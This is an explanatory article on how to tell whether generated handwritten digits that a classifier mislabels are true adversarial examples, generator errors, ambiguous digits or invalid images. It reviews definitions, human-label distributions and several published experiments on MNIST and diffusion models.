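# Adversarial example or ambiguous digit? How to judge generated images that a classifier gets wrong

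## When does a misclassified generated digit count as an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning system gets wrong although people get it right. Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters in 2004 and against image-labelling neural networks about ten years later (NIST, 2025). They usually make one by changing a real picture so slightly that nobody notices, yet the network's label changes. Since 2018, researchers have also used generative models to create adversarial images from scratch. They often use handwritten digits because there are only ten possible answers and people rarely disagree about them. But people do sometimes disagree, and a newly generated digit comes with no record of what it shows.

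Suppose a researcher asks a generator for a 9, and a classifier, a program that assigns each image to one of the ten digits, labels the result a 4. If the image plainly shows a 9, the classifier has misread it and the image is a true adversarial example. If it plainly shows a 4, the classifier is right and the generator drew the wrong digit, which is a generator error. The image may also be an ambiguous digit, one that careful people disagree about, because a 4 with a closed top and a 9 with a straight stem are nearly the same shape. Or it may be an invalid image, a tangle of strokes that people do not recognise as any digit. Only a true adversarial example is evidence that the classifier misreads legible digits.

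### Digits, classifiers and generators

Most of the experiments use MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 784 pixels, stored as numbers between 0 and 1, and a label from 0 to 9.

A classifier turns those 784 numbers into ten confidence scores that add up to one. For an image x, f(y|x) is the score for digit y, and f(x) is the label, which is the digit with the highest score. A tidy 9 might score 0.98 for 9 and 0.01 for 4. High accuracy on MNIST is easy to reach. *Deceptive Diffusion* (Beerens, Higham and Higham, 2024) trained a generator to fool a small network that had labelled 99.02% of the test images correctly.

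A conditional generator takes a requested digit y and a list of random numbers z, and returns an image g(z, y). Changing z while keeping y fixed should produce the same digit in different handwriting. In one common design, the generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator trains against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, with the label as an extra input. In both designs, training pushes the generator toward images that match the requested label, but nothing guarantees that an image requested as a 9 shows a 9.

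Researchers usually summarise the outcome in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each requested label and a column for each label the classifier gave. Suppose someone requests 100 images each of 4, 7 and 9 and runs a classifier over all 300, with these invented results:

| Requested | Classified as 4 | Classified as 7 | Classified as 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 95 | 3 |
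| 9 | 22 | 6 | 72 |

The diagonal holds the images whose classifier label matches the requested digit. The other 37 give a misclassification rate of 12.3%. The table would be the same whether the classifier or the generator was at fault. For example, if the 22 images requested as 9 and classified as 4 all plainly show 9s, the classifier has a serious weakness, but if they all plainly show 4s, the classifier labeled them correctly and the generator is bad at 9s.

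### Inherited labels and requested labels

An attacker who alters a real 9 starts with an image already labelled 9 in the dataset, then looks for a change of limited size that makes the classifier give a different label. A common limit is that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount ε, say 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the limit is small enough, the altered image still shows a 9, so it keeps the original label and nobody has to check it again. NIST still describes adversarial images mainly this way, as altered samples that people continue to recognise as the original class. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks, call such an example "grounded" because it comes from a harmless sample with a known label.

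A digit generated from scratch has no original image to take its label from. It has only the label requested from the generator, which may not match the digit produced. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) trained a generator with two rewards, one for realistic digits and one for digits that the target classifier (the one they meant to fool) gets wrong. The two rewards conflicted. When the reward for fooling the classifier dominated, the share of misclassified images rose to almost 100% and the images became noticeably unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues point out that this is a problem because the correct label may then change as well. The generator could also increase the misclassification rate by producing 4s when asked for 9s. A rising rate can therefore mean that the attack is improving or that the generator is getting worse.

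*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) shows that its attack becomes the traditional one if a lookup table replaces the generator. Given the label 9, the table returns a stored test image of a 9, and the attacker adds a little noise to it. A network that generates new images can produce the wrong digit, but the table can't unless the data is mislabelled.

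### The oracle definition

Song and colleagues also gave a formal definition for images made from scratch, using two functions. The classifier f assigns a label to any image, including pure static. The oracle o represents human judgement and gives the correct label, but only for images in a set O, the ones that look realistic to people. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image x in O for which o(x) ≠ f(x).

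Traditional adversarial examples are a special case. The image x must also lie within ε of some test image x′ that the classifier labels correctly, and the oracle must give x and x′ the same label. Song and colleagues drop the conditions involving x′ and require only that the oracle and classifier disagree about x.

For an image requested as a 9 and classified as a 4, the definition gives sensible results in the clear cases. If o(x) = 9, the image is adversarial. If o(x) = 4, the oracle and classifier agree, and the generator produced the wrong digit. If the image shows no digit, it falls outside O and cannot be adversarial, however high the classifier's confidence. That last result depends on how one defines an adversarial example. Fenaux and Kerschbaum allow the true label to be ⊥ (undefined) and count as adversarial any input that someone crafted to get an incorrect answer. On a natural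 reading, a scribble crafted to be classified as a 4 would then qualify, because its true label is ⊥.

Dunn and colleagues adopt the definition but widen O to include any input with a recognisable class, realistic or not. A legible 9 surrounded by grey specks that no pen would leave falls within this wider domain but outside the one Song and colleagues use. The wider domain seems better for deciding whether a classifier misread a digit, because that depends on whether people can read the image, not on whether they would take it for a scan of real handwriting.

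The definition doesn't require an attacker. A real 9 from the test set that the classifier misclassifies satisfies it, and so does a misclassified but clear 9 from a generator that wasn't trained to deceive. *MagNet* (2017), which proposed a defence against adversarial examples, also takes the prevailing human judgement as the truth, but it excludes naturally occurring images on the grounds that misclassifying those is ordinary test error. This exclusion changes which images are called adversarial, but not how people determine what an image shows.

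If the generator were ideal, every image requested as a 9 would show a 9, and o(g(z, y)) = y would always hold. Every mismatch between the requested digit and the classifier's label would then be a true adversarial example, and nobody would need to check the images. Song and colleagues did not claim that their generator was ideal, and they paid crowd workers to label the images.

### When people give more than one answer

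The oracle o(x) returns one label per image, but an ambiguous digit has no single correct label, so the label it returns is arbitrary. A distribution over labels describes such an image better. Let p(y|x) be the share of careful readers who would call image x the digit y. If 52 readers in 100 see a 9 and 45 see a 4, then p(9|x) = 0.52 and p(4|x) = 0.45.

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, use the same notation and define an image as truly ambiguous when p(y|x) is above zero for more than one class. Their definition assumes a hypothetical, perfectly trained expert. It is too strict for real people, since one mistaken keypress among a hundred answers would make any image ambiguous, so anyone who applies it to them has to choose a threshold. People do disagree about some digits in practice. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing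 Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, showed people almost 20,000 digits generated to sit between two classes and got divided answers on more than half.

Ten digits are not quite enough for the distribution. Shares over the digits must add up to one, so a reader who sees no digit at all needs an eleventh answer. Without it people have to guess, and an invalid image looks like a very ambiguous one. With it, the four explanations for the image requested as a 9 and classified as a 4 become four shapes of distribution. The numbers are invented:

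| Explanation | p(9\|x) | p(4\|x) | Any other digit | No digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True adversarial example | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Generator error | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ambiguous digit | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Invalid image | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

Letting the oracle return the most popular answer is a poor fix, because the verdict on the classifier can then depend on too few readers. The most popular answer for the ambiguous digit is 9 and the classifier labeled it 4, so the image counts as an adversarial example, just as the clear 9 does. If four of the hundred readers changed their answers from 9 to 4, the most popular answer would become 4 and the same image would count as correctly classified.

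A more recent definition, based on the distribution of human labels, has the same problem. It comes from *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing altered images on people by Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025). They assume that the original image has exactly one correct label, sensibly arguing that otherwise an attacker could claim success by pushing the classifier from one valid answer to another. But the altered image only has to keep the same most common label, so a clear 9 still passes if it is altered until 52% of the human labels are 9 and 45% are another digit. Their definition also excludes images made from scratch, because it compares each image with the one it came from.

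The table leaves out one way the four explanations can overlap. If people clearly read the image as a 7, the generator drew the wrong digit and the classifier mislabeled it, so the image is both a generator error and a true adversarial example. It counts under the oracle definition because 7 ≠ 4, but Song and colleagues would score it as a failure because they required the human label to match the requested one.

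A classifier's confidence scores have the same form as p(y|x) but can differ from it completely. A classifier may split its confidence between 4 and 9 on an image that every reader calls a 9, or put 0.99 on 4 for an image that readers are evenly divided on. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 MNIST test images on which an ordinary classifier's scores were most spread out and looked for digits that people might also dispute. They kept 18, and thought only a few of those were clearly ambiguous. Some of the rest were illegible, and others were normal digits that were hard only for the classifier.

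### Excusable and inexcusable errors

Some images fall between a clear 9 and an even split, and most people would read them as a 9 after a second look. Misclassifying one of these is a mistake, but hardly the kind that made adversarial examples famous. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tried to find out how many adversarial errors are excusable in this way. Digits are poorly suited to that question because their correct labels can't be computed, so Kindermans and Staats built a task with computable labels.

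The Squiggles task is to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A list of numbers, the latent code, determines the curve's shape. A program computes 100 points along the curve and uses them both to draw a 60-by-60-pixel image and to check whether the curve intersects itself. Gradually changing the code bends the curve until two strokes touch and the correct answer changes. This is the true class boundary, and an image's distance from it measures difficulty without relying on the classifier under study. To estimate the distance, Kindermans and Staats pushed the code towards the boundary with nine strengths, from 0.01875 to 4.8, recomputed the true label each time, and took the weakest push that changed it. The search can miss a shorter route, so the estimate is an upper bound. They steered the search with a second network, trained on another family of curves, so that errors particular to the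 classifier under study would not affect the measurement.

A standard image network trained on 66 million curves, none of them repeated, classified 98.75% of new curves correctly. Its ordinary mistakes were mostly on images near the true class boundary. Of the misclassified images, 53% lay within the smallest measured distance of that boundary, compared with 6% of images in general.

An attack then altered the pixels directly, by an amount that is very hard to see, and cut the network's accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. The misclassified images lay as far from the boundary as typical images do, so difficulty doesn't explain the errors. Many were curves with an obvious crossing that the network now labelled as having none. Such mistakes are inexcusable because no human viewer would make them.

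A different attack altered the latent code, and the drawing program then produced the image from it. Because the program draws a proper curve from any code, this attack stays on the data manifold, the thin set of images that the process behind the data can produce, within the far larger set of all possible pixel grids. The most effective attack of this kind still left accuracy at 94.8%. The errors it found were closer to the true boundary than typical images, though not as close as the network's ordinary mistakes, and the examples in the paper look like borderline cases. Larger changes to the code did not make the attack more effective, because they altered the true label more often and could move the curve past the boundary to a shape that was easier to classify.

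If pixel attacks work by moving images off the manifold, then training on a thicker manifold should make them less effective. Kindermans and Staats added random noise to the training images, so that slightly corrupted curves became normal data. Accuracy under the same pixel attack was now 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were again near the boundary.

Later work on photographs supports this account of where the inexcusable errors come from. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. For a standard network and small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, the resulting images spread across about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of a single class spread across about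 10. The researchers argue that the images the network confidently calls cats fill so much of the space that any other picture has one close by, and that people would recognise almost none of these images as cats. They did not test digits, but if the same holds there, a high confidence score is no evidence that a generated image is valid.

Kindermans and Staats acknowledge limits to the Squiggles result. A few errors remained far from the boundary even after training with noise. When they doubled the image resolution and scaled the attack to match, accuracy with noise training fell to 88.52%, and they do not expect the defence to scale indefinitely. Their network also had about 1,100 times as many training images as MNIST contains, all correctly labelled.

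Searching a generator's random inputs for a 9 that the classifier labels a 4 is much like an attack on the latent code, and the better the generator, the closer the search stays to real handwriting. On Squiggles, the remaining errors that close to the real data turned out to be borderline. A good generator paired with a good classifier will therefore probably produce misclassified images that include a fair number of doubtful 4s and 9s. But a classifier trained on only 60,000 images may still make plenty of clear mistakes for the search to find, and the crowd workers hired by Song and colleagues did agree with the requested label for most of the images. The share of doubtful images has to be measured for each pair of generator and classifier.

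Squiggles and digits also differ in whether borderline cases have a right answer. If a curve comes very close to touching itself but doesn't, a network that says it does is wrong, even if nobody can see the gap. An ambiguous digit has no such hidden fact to settle its label. Kindermans and Staats remark that a 7 and a 1 in MNIST can be indistinguishable, but the writer of an MNIST digit at least meant one or the other. Nobody wrote a generated image, so if its readers split evenly between 9 and 4, a classifier that answers 4 has not made a mistake.

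## What does a classifier's confusion matrix show about generated digits?

Beerens and colleagues trained a generator to draw digits that a classifier almost always gets wrong, and most of their evidence is confusion matrices. They posted the work in 2024 and published it in 2025 with the same numbers. They report no human labels, so the experiment is a good test of how much a confusion matrix can show without them.

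### The deceptive diffusion experiment

The target classifier had 99.02% test accuracy and was based on LeNet, an early network design for reading handwritten digits. Beerens and colleagues first attacked it in the traditional way, by altering the 60,000 training images with a standard program called PGDL2. The program shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that makes the classifier's current label less likely, then repeats, here up to 1,000 times. They limited the total change to 2 in the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Turning four pixels from black to white reaches this limit, as does changing all 784 pixels by about 0.07. Any wrong label counted as a success, and the attack succeeded on 51,918 images, or 86.5%.

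The next step was to train a diffusion model on those 51,918 altered images under their original labels. If PGDL2 had altered a 9 until the classifier classified it as a 4, the image went into the training set as a 9. The classifier influenced the generator only through this choice of images.

Beerens and colleagues then requested 100 images of each digit and ran the classifier on all 1,000. It gave 93.6% of them a label other than the requested one. They illustrate the process with a real 3 that the classifier called an 8 after the PGDL2 attack. When they requested a new image of a 3, the classifier labeled the result a 5.

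### The same rate as a score for the generator

A misclassification rate of 93.6% means that the classifier's label matched the requested digit 6.4% of the time. People who build generators often compute the same match rate, but to grade the generator. Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, call it GAN-test. They train a classifier on real images and compare its accuracy on generated images with its accuracy on real ones. If it is much less accurate on the generated images, they conclude that the generator has not captured the data and its images are poor. By that standard, a generator that scores 6.4% is very poor.

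Recent papers still use the match rate. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) uses it to measure "generation validity". *Enriching Earth Observation labeled data with Quantum Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2025) uses it to check whether generated satellite images show the requested kind of land, and assumes that the classifier is wrong only about 1% of the time. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary images, but the classifier's error rate on those is a poor guide to its error rate on images made to fool it.

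One group of researchers trusts the classifier and attributes mismatches to the generator, while Beerens and colleagues do the reverse. Either may be right in a given case. The matrix also hides invalid images because it has no column for them. *Manifold-Aware Perturbations for Constrained Generative Modeling* (2026) uses an MNIST classifier to count how many of each digit a generator produces, and warns that the classifier assigns a digit label even to illegible images.

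### What each explanation predicts

The pattern of mismatches might still be more informative than the total. In the row for images requested as a 9, clear 9s that fool the classifier should be labeled as whichever digits the attack tends to push 9s toward. If the generator drew the wrong digit, the label should be the digit it drew, most likely one similar to a 9. Ambiguous drawings should be labeled as the digits they half resemble. Invalid images, such as scribbles with no trace of the requested digit, would get the same mix of labels whatever digit was requested, so all ten rows would look alike.

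The first three explanations all put an image in the 4 column, so the column alone can't distinguish them. On real handwriting, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) found that confusions between 4s and 9s were the most common error. Some of those confusions may not be the classifier's fault. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) shows MNIST test images whose official labels look wrong to people, including a "9" that a network classified as a 4.

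Deliberate attacks also tend to make classifiers confuse digits that look alike. *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that when an attack on MNIST could produce any wrong label, 53.5% of the misclassified 4s were labeled as 9s. The paper suggests that turning an image into a similar one is easier because the attack can reuse many of the original pixels. In photographs of house numbers, *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that 6s and 8s were especially likely to be mistaken for each other under attack. The tendency extends beyond digits. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and Pintor, 2021) found that 71% of the altered photographs that fooled both the attacked network and a second one were assigned to one of the five classes ranked highest for the original photograph.

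A high count in the 9 row and 4 column is therefore weak evidence for any of the three. Even when all the errors are between look-alike digits, this doesn't count for or against true adversarial examples.

### Correlated rows

Beerens and colleagues also compared their generator's matrix with the matrix for the original PGDL2 attack. For each digit, they computed the correlation between its ten-cell rows in the two matrices. The correlation was lowest for 3 (0.79), 6 (0.82) and 2 (0.88). For the other digits, it ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, with 0.96 for 9.

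The generator received only the altered images and their original labels, so it could only have learned which wrong label to provoke from the pixels. The most likely explanation for these high correlations is that whatever made the classifier mislabel the training images also makes it mislabel the new ones. The correlations are also evidence that the generated images aren't pure scribbles, provided that the rows of the attack's own confusion matrix differ from digit to digit, as *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* found for the attack it studied.

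They are much less useful for telling a fooled classifier from an ambiguous drawing. In the invented data below, the first row gives the classifier's labels for 100 attacked 9s, and each of the other three gives its labels for 100 images from a different generator that was asked for 9s. The columns for 0, 1, 2 and 6 are empty in every row, but the correlations include them.

| Images | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Correlation with first row |
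|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked 9s | 6 | 58 | 5 | 21 | 10 | 0 | |
| Clear 9s that fool the classifier | 9 | 49 | 8 | 22 | 12 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Drawings that are part 9 and part another digit | 2 | 70 | 1 | 24 | 3 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Clear 4s and 7s | 0 | 72 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

All three generators pass the test about equally well, although the classifier is at fault only with the first. A correlation over ten cells depends mostly on the largest values. Two rows that both peak at 4 and have a smaller peak at 7 will correlate strongly regardless of the values in the other eight cells.

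A smaller difference between the two matrices is that the PGDL2 matrix covers all 60,000 images, including the 13.5% on which the attack failed, which are on the diagonal. The generator was trained only on images where the attack succeeded. Even a perfect copy of its training data would therefore not reach a correlation of exactly 1 in a row with failed attacks, so this difference may account for some of the shortfall in the lower correlations.

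### The empty cell for 9

When the model was asked to generate 100 images of a 9, the classifier labelled none of them as a 9. Beerens and colleagues print all 100 next to attacked 9s from the training set, and conclude that the model is "capable of producing convincing adversarial images". Readers can judge from the printed images whether they are convincing. The classifier's result is separate evidence, and it is weaker than it seems.

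If the classifier called none of 100 generated 4s a 9, that would be strong evidence against one kind of ambiguity, in which the generator draws shapes halfway between a 4 and a 9 with no bias toward either. The classifier would call about half of such shapes 9s, so the chance of it calling none of 100 a 9 would be effectively zero.

But the generator was trained only on images that the classifier had already mislabelled, so the classifier labelled none of the 9s in the training set as 9s. A generator that copied this set well would leave the cell empty whatever the images looked like to people. If PGDL2 had pushed every 9 just far enough to be ambiguous and to land on the 4 side of the classifier's boundary, the generator would have learned to draw ambiguous digits on that side. A generator that simply drew 4s would also leave the cell empty. The zero is good evidence that the generator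 copied its training data closely in this row, but we need other evidence to tell whether those training images still look like 9s.

### What the clean control rules out

Before training on altered images, Beerens and colleagues trained the same kind of diffusion model on the original 60,000 images. The classifier gave 99.5% of the generated images the requested label. In the confusion matrix's row for 7, it labelled 98% as 7s and 2% as 3s.

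This is a useful control, because a match is better evidence than a mismatch. For an image to match by mistake, the generator would have to draw, say, a 4 when asked for a 9, and the classifier would have to misread that 4 as a 9. Two errors could cancel out occasionally, but hardly in 99.5% of cases, when the generator had trained on ordinary digits and nothing rewarded it for fooling anyone. It is therefore very unlikely that the 93.6% arose because the program mixed up the requested labels, the diffusion model couldn't draw ten different digits, or the classifier had general difficulty with generated images.

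The control was trained on clean digits, so it can't show how different training data affected the deceptive model. If some of that model's training images were damaged or ambiguous, it may have learned to generate damaged or ambiguous digits.

### The partly poisoned models

Beerens and colleagues also trained a new generator on each mixture of clean and attacked images to see how the effect depended on the training data. For each mixture, they took the MNIST images that PGDL2 had attacked successfully and replaced a fixed share of each digit's clean images with their attacked versions. They again generated 100 images per digit.

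The last column below is a simple prediction. It assumes that a generator produces clean-style and attacked-style images in the same proportions as its training data, and that the classifier mislabels 0.5% of the clean-style images and 93.6% of the attacked-style ones, as it did for the two unmixed models.

| Attacked share of training data | Misclassified images | Simple prediction |
|---|---|---|
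| 20% | 16.8% | 19.1% |
| 40% | 35.4% | 37.7% |
| 60% | 53.8% | 56.4% |
| 80% | 72.8% | 75.0% |

All four observed rates are two or three percentage points below the prediction. Each gap is about as large as chance could produce in 1,000 images, but four gaps in the same direction may mean that the generators slightly favour the clean style. Otherwise, the prediction fits very well.

This series rules out a fluke in the training of the fully attacked model and leaves little doubt that the attacked images cause the misclassifications. It also suggests that the generators draw some 9s in the clean style and others in the attacked style, rather than blending the two. If a half-and-half mixture had taught the generator to draw 9s with half-strength alterations, most of those alterations would probably have been too weak to change the label. The misclassification rate would then have stayed low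 at first and risen sharply later, instead of following a straight line.

However, all four explanations predict the same line. If the attacked images teach the generator to draw ambiguous digits, the share of ambiguous digits should rise with the share of attacked images, just as the share of true adversarial examples would. The same goes for generator errors and invalid images. The series shows that the misclassifications come from the attacked images, so choosing between the explanations depends on what those images look like and how faithfully the generator reproduces them.

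### How precise are the cells?

A thousand images are enough for a fairly precise overall rate. The standard error of a proportion p from n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.0077 for p = 0.936 and n = 1,000, so about two standard errors either way gives a range of 92% to 95%. If the clean control also had 1,000 images, its 99.5% is consistent with a true rate of about 98.8% to 99.8%, which includes the classifier's 99.02% accuracy on real digits. Shmelkov and colleagues treat a match rate well above accuracy on real data as a sign that the generator has memorised its training images, but the difference here is too small to suggest that.

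Individual cells are much less precise, because each row has only 100 images. A cell with 50 of them has a range of about 40% to 60%, and a cell with 2 has a range of about 0.2% to 7%. The standard formula doesn't work for an empty cell, because it gives an error of zero. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing none in 100 images is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. This drops below 5% once q passes 2.95%, so an empty cell would be surprising at any higher rate. The classifier might therefore accept up to about 3% of the generator's 9s as 9s, even though it accepted none of the 100 in the sample.

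These ranges cover only random variation in which images one trained generator produced. Retraining the generator from a different random start, or retraining the classifier, could shift the rates further. Generating a million more images would make the rate in every cell precise, but would not help decide whether a misclassified 9 is really a 9.

### The class-aware Fréchet distance

Beerens and colleagues offer one further measure besides the matrices, a distance between the generated images and real MNIST. A Fréchet distance compares two sets of images through the eyes of a neural network. The network's last layer, the one that produces the label, is removed, and what remains turns each image into a list of numbers called features, 128 of them in this case. One then computes the average feature list μ and the covariance matrix C for the real images (r) and for the generated images (g),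 and combines them:

‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½)

The result is zero when both sets have the same averages and covariances, and grows as these differ more. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed the class-aware version, which computes a distance for each digit and averages the ten. The separate distances can show that a generator is better at some digits than others. One of their MNIST generators scored 78 on 1s but 299 on 2s. They also warn that the result depends on the network that supplies the features, so generators should be compared only with the same network.

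The usual choice is Inception-v3, a network for classifying photographs. MNIST images are tiny, so Beerens and colleagues used their own digit classifier, the one they had attacked with PGDL2. The distance from real MNIST rose steadily with the share of attacked training data. For the generator trained only on attacked images, it was close to the distance for the PGDL2 images. Beerens and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator mimics attacked data, at least by this measure.

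Two similar distances are not enough to support that conclusion, because both are measured from real MNIST, and two points can be equally far from a third without being close to each other. The row correlations are better evidence of mimicry.

A more serious problem is that the distance is not an independent check on what the images show, because the classifier computes its label directly from those 128 features. If it labels an image a 4, the features must favour a 4, whether the image is a clear 9 that fools the classifier, an ambiguous digit on the 4 side of the decision boundary, or an actual 4. All three would raise the distance for images requested as a 9. Beerens and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that the features naturally differ because the attacks target the classifier.

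Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* that manipulating images can make such a distance badly misleading. They changed photographs by at most 0.01 per pixel, too little to see, and the Fréchet distance between the originals and the altered copies rose from 0 to about 7,900. They also adjusted random noise until its Inception features resembled those of real photographs, and the noise scored a nearly perfect 1.05. Replacing Inception with a version trained to resist attacks made the distance harder to manipulate. A similar replacement would have improved the digit experiment, but a Fréchet distance describes whole sets of images and can't show which individual 9s are legible.

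### The follow-up on photographs

In both versions of the paper, Beerens and colleagues propose future work on images that fool a range of independent classifiers, but they report no results from a second classifier. The 2025 version links to their code, so other researchers can regenerate the digits and ask people to label them.

Two of the three researchers have since moved to photographs. In *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models*, Beerens and Higham (2025) very slightly altered the internal parameters of Stable Diffusion v2, a public model that generates pictures from written descriptions, so that Inception-v3 would misclassify the model's pictures of one chosen class. The results varied widely by class. Accuracy fell from 90% to 3% on pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, and from 98% to 28% on English springer spaniels, but only from 100% to 98% on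 French horns.

Inception-v3 recognised only 42% of the unaltered model's cassette players and 62% of its petrol pumps. The 58% misclassification rate for cassette players arose without any attack, either because the model draws them badly or because the classifier recognises them badly. Someone who saw only the attacked model's 74% misclassification rate for cassette players might attribute all of it to the attack.

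The new experiment has one clear advantage over the deceptive diffusion digits because each altered picture has a partner from the original model, which the digits lack. Beerens and Higham could pair the pictures by giving the original and altered models the same random starting noise, since the two models are nearly identical. If the partner plainly shows a tench, the altered picture can take that label, as a slightly altered test image does.

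The checks on the pictures are limited. The same Inception-v3 network guided the attack and scored the results. Beerens and Higham looked at the pairs and judged the pictures indistinguishable, but they report no labels from other people. They also measured Fréchet distances from the original model's pictures. For tench, the distance was about 90 when the attack was on tench and 30 to 48 when it was on another class. If the distance used the usual Inception features, that increase could come from visible damage or simply from the attack on Inception.

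### Searching a GAN for digits that confuse the classifier

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, left the generator unchanged and instead searched for random inputs that make it produce digits the classifier has trouble with. Their generator was a GAN that takes a list of 100 random numbers as input, and their classifier was a simple network with more than 99% accuracy.

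The search imitates natural selection. It starts with 50 random lists, generates an image from each, and scores each image's fitness based on the classifier's confidence. It then combines high-scoring lists, with occasional random changes, and repeats the process for 400 generations. Nesmachnow and Toutouh ran the search 30 times per digit with each of two fitness functions. The first, f₁, is one minus the classifier's highest confidence score, so it rewards general uncertainty. The second, f₂, is the sum of two terms, one largest when the top two scores are equal and the other largest when the requested digit's score is zero.

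Each function produced 1.5 million images. The classifier mislabelled 24% of the images from f₁ and 35% of those from f₂, and the paper reports these as success rates.

It is worth working out what the functions reward. These confidence scores are invented, for an image requested as a 9:

| Classifier's confidence | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 99% for 9, 1% for 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 99% for 4, 1% for 9 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
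| 50% for 4, 50% for 9 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 50% for 4, 50% for 7 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 10% for every digit | 0.90 | 1.90 |

A clear 9 that the classifier confidently labels a 4 would be the ideal adversarial example. Under f₁, it scores no better than a 9 that the classifier labels correctly. Under f₂, it scores much better than the correctly labelled 9, but still worse than an image for which the classifier's output is split evenly between 4 and 9. Both functions therefore favour images that might be ambiguous, but those images aren't always ambiguous, since the output can also be split for a digit that every reader finds obvious.

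The results also include many confident errors. Under f₂, the classifier mislabelled 108,399 of the images requested as a 3, and for 22,976 of those it gave a wrong digit, usually 9, more than 90% confidence. Under f₁, it mislabelled 58,512, and in about a quarter of them no digit reached 50% confidence. The paper prints ten 3s that the classifier labelled as 9s with at least 98% confidence.

Nesmachnow and Toutouh also count a second kind of success, in which the classifier narrowly favors the requested label. The top two scores were less than 0.1 apart for 56,796 images under f₁ and 33,265 under f₂. By the oracle definition, these images are not adversarial examples if the requested label is right. If the digit is ambiguous, a nearly even split is the best answer a classifier could give.

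One of the paper's requirements is that people should be able to classify the images correctly. It states that all the generated images met this requirement, but it doesn't say who checked the labels, how many images they looked at or how they recorded their answers. The two functions produced three million digits in total, which would take one person almost five weeks to view at one per second without sleep. The statement is best read as the researchers' impression of a sample. Fazlija and colleagues found similar problems when they reviewed papers on adversarial images that go beyond small pixel changes. Many of the papers don't evaluate image quality at all, and others rely on automatic measures that predict human perception poorly.

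The counts are also less precise than their size suggests. Successive generations come from the same few lists of numbers, so many of the images are probably similar. The 30 runs per digit may be a better guide to the effective sample size than the 150,000 images.

The digit 9 shows how much the rates depend on the method. It was the hardest digit for the evolutionary search, which produced only 3,918 misclassified images under f₁ and 1,698 under f₂, or about 3% and 1% of those requested. The deceptive diffusion model produced 100 misclassified images out of 100. Nesmachnow and Toutouh suggest that 9 may be hard to attack because it resembles other digits, though the resemblance would seem to make mistakes more likely. The two experiments used different generators, classifiers and attacks, so neither rate is much evidence of how easily 9s in general can fool a classifier.

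Missing labels also affect comparisons between attacks. Nesmachnow and Toutouh tested their evolutionary algorithm against a simpler search that makes small random changes and restarts when it gets stuck. With the same number of attempts and f₂ as the goal, the evolutionary algorithm found 523,273 misclassified digits and the simpler search found 410,017. The evolutionary algorithm is clearly better at finding images that the classifier mislabels, but it may also be better at finding 3s that people would struggle to read, so the extra 113,256 images could be legible or ambiguous.

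## What reasons are there to trust the requested label?

Counting every mismatch as a success means treating the requested label as correct without asking anyone what the image shows. Researchers have given two reasons to do this. First, if an image began as a real 9 and changed only slightly, it should still show a 9. Second, if classifiers make more mistakes than generators do, a mismatch is more likely to be a classifier error. Both reasons are reasonable to a degree, but they get weaker as the classifier gets harder to fool.

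### The size of a change and its appearance

The inheritance argument depends on what counts as a slight change. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel, while an ℓ2 limit caps the combined change across the image. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.3, which gives an ℓ2 size of 8.4. That is far above the ℓ2 limit of 2 that Beerens and colleagues used for the deceptive diffusion training set.

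Neither measure depends on where the changed pixels are. Scattering ten grey pixels across the background of a 4 counts as the same size of change as using them to close its top, even though only closing the top makes the digit resemble a 9.

### Changes within the limit that alter the digit

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tried to change the digit that people see while staying within the limits used for ordinary adversarial examples. They call the results invariance-based adversarial examples because the classifier wrongly keeps its answer after the digit has changed.

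Their program takes a real digit and finds a similar-looking training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then moves the real digit toward that image as far as the limit permits. The program does not use a classifier. They also made some images by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a label counted only if at least 70% of them agreed on it.

| Limit on the change | How the images were made | Images whose human label changed |
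|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ of 0.3 | By program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4 | By program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4 | By hand | 88% |
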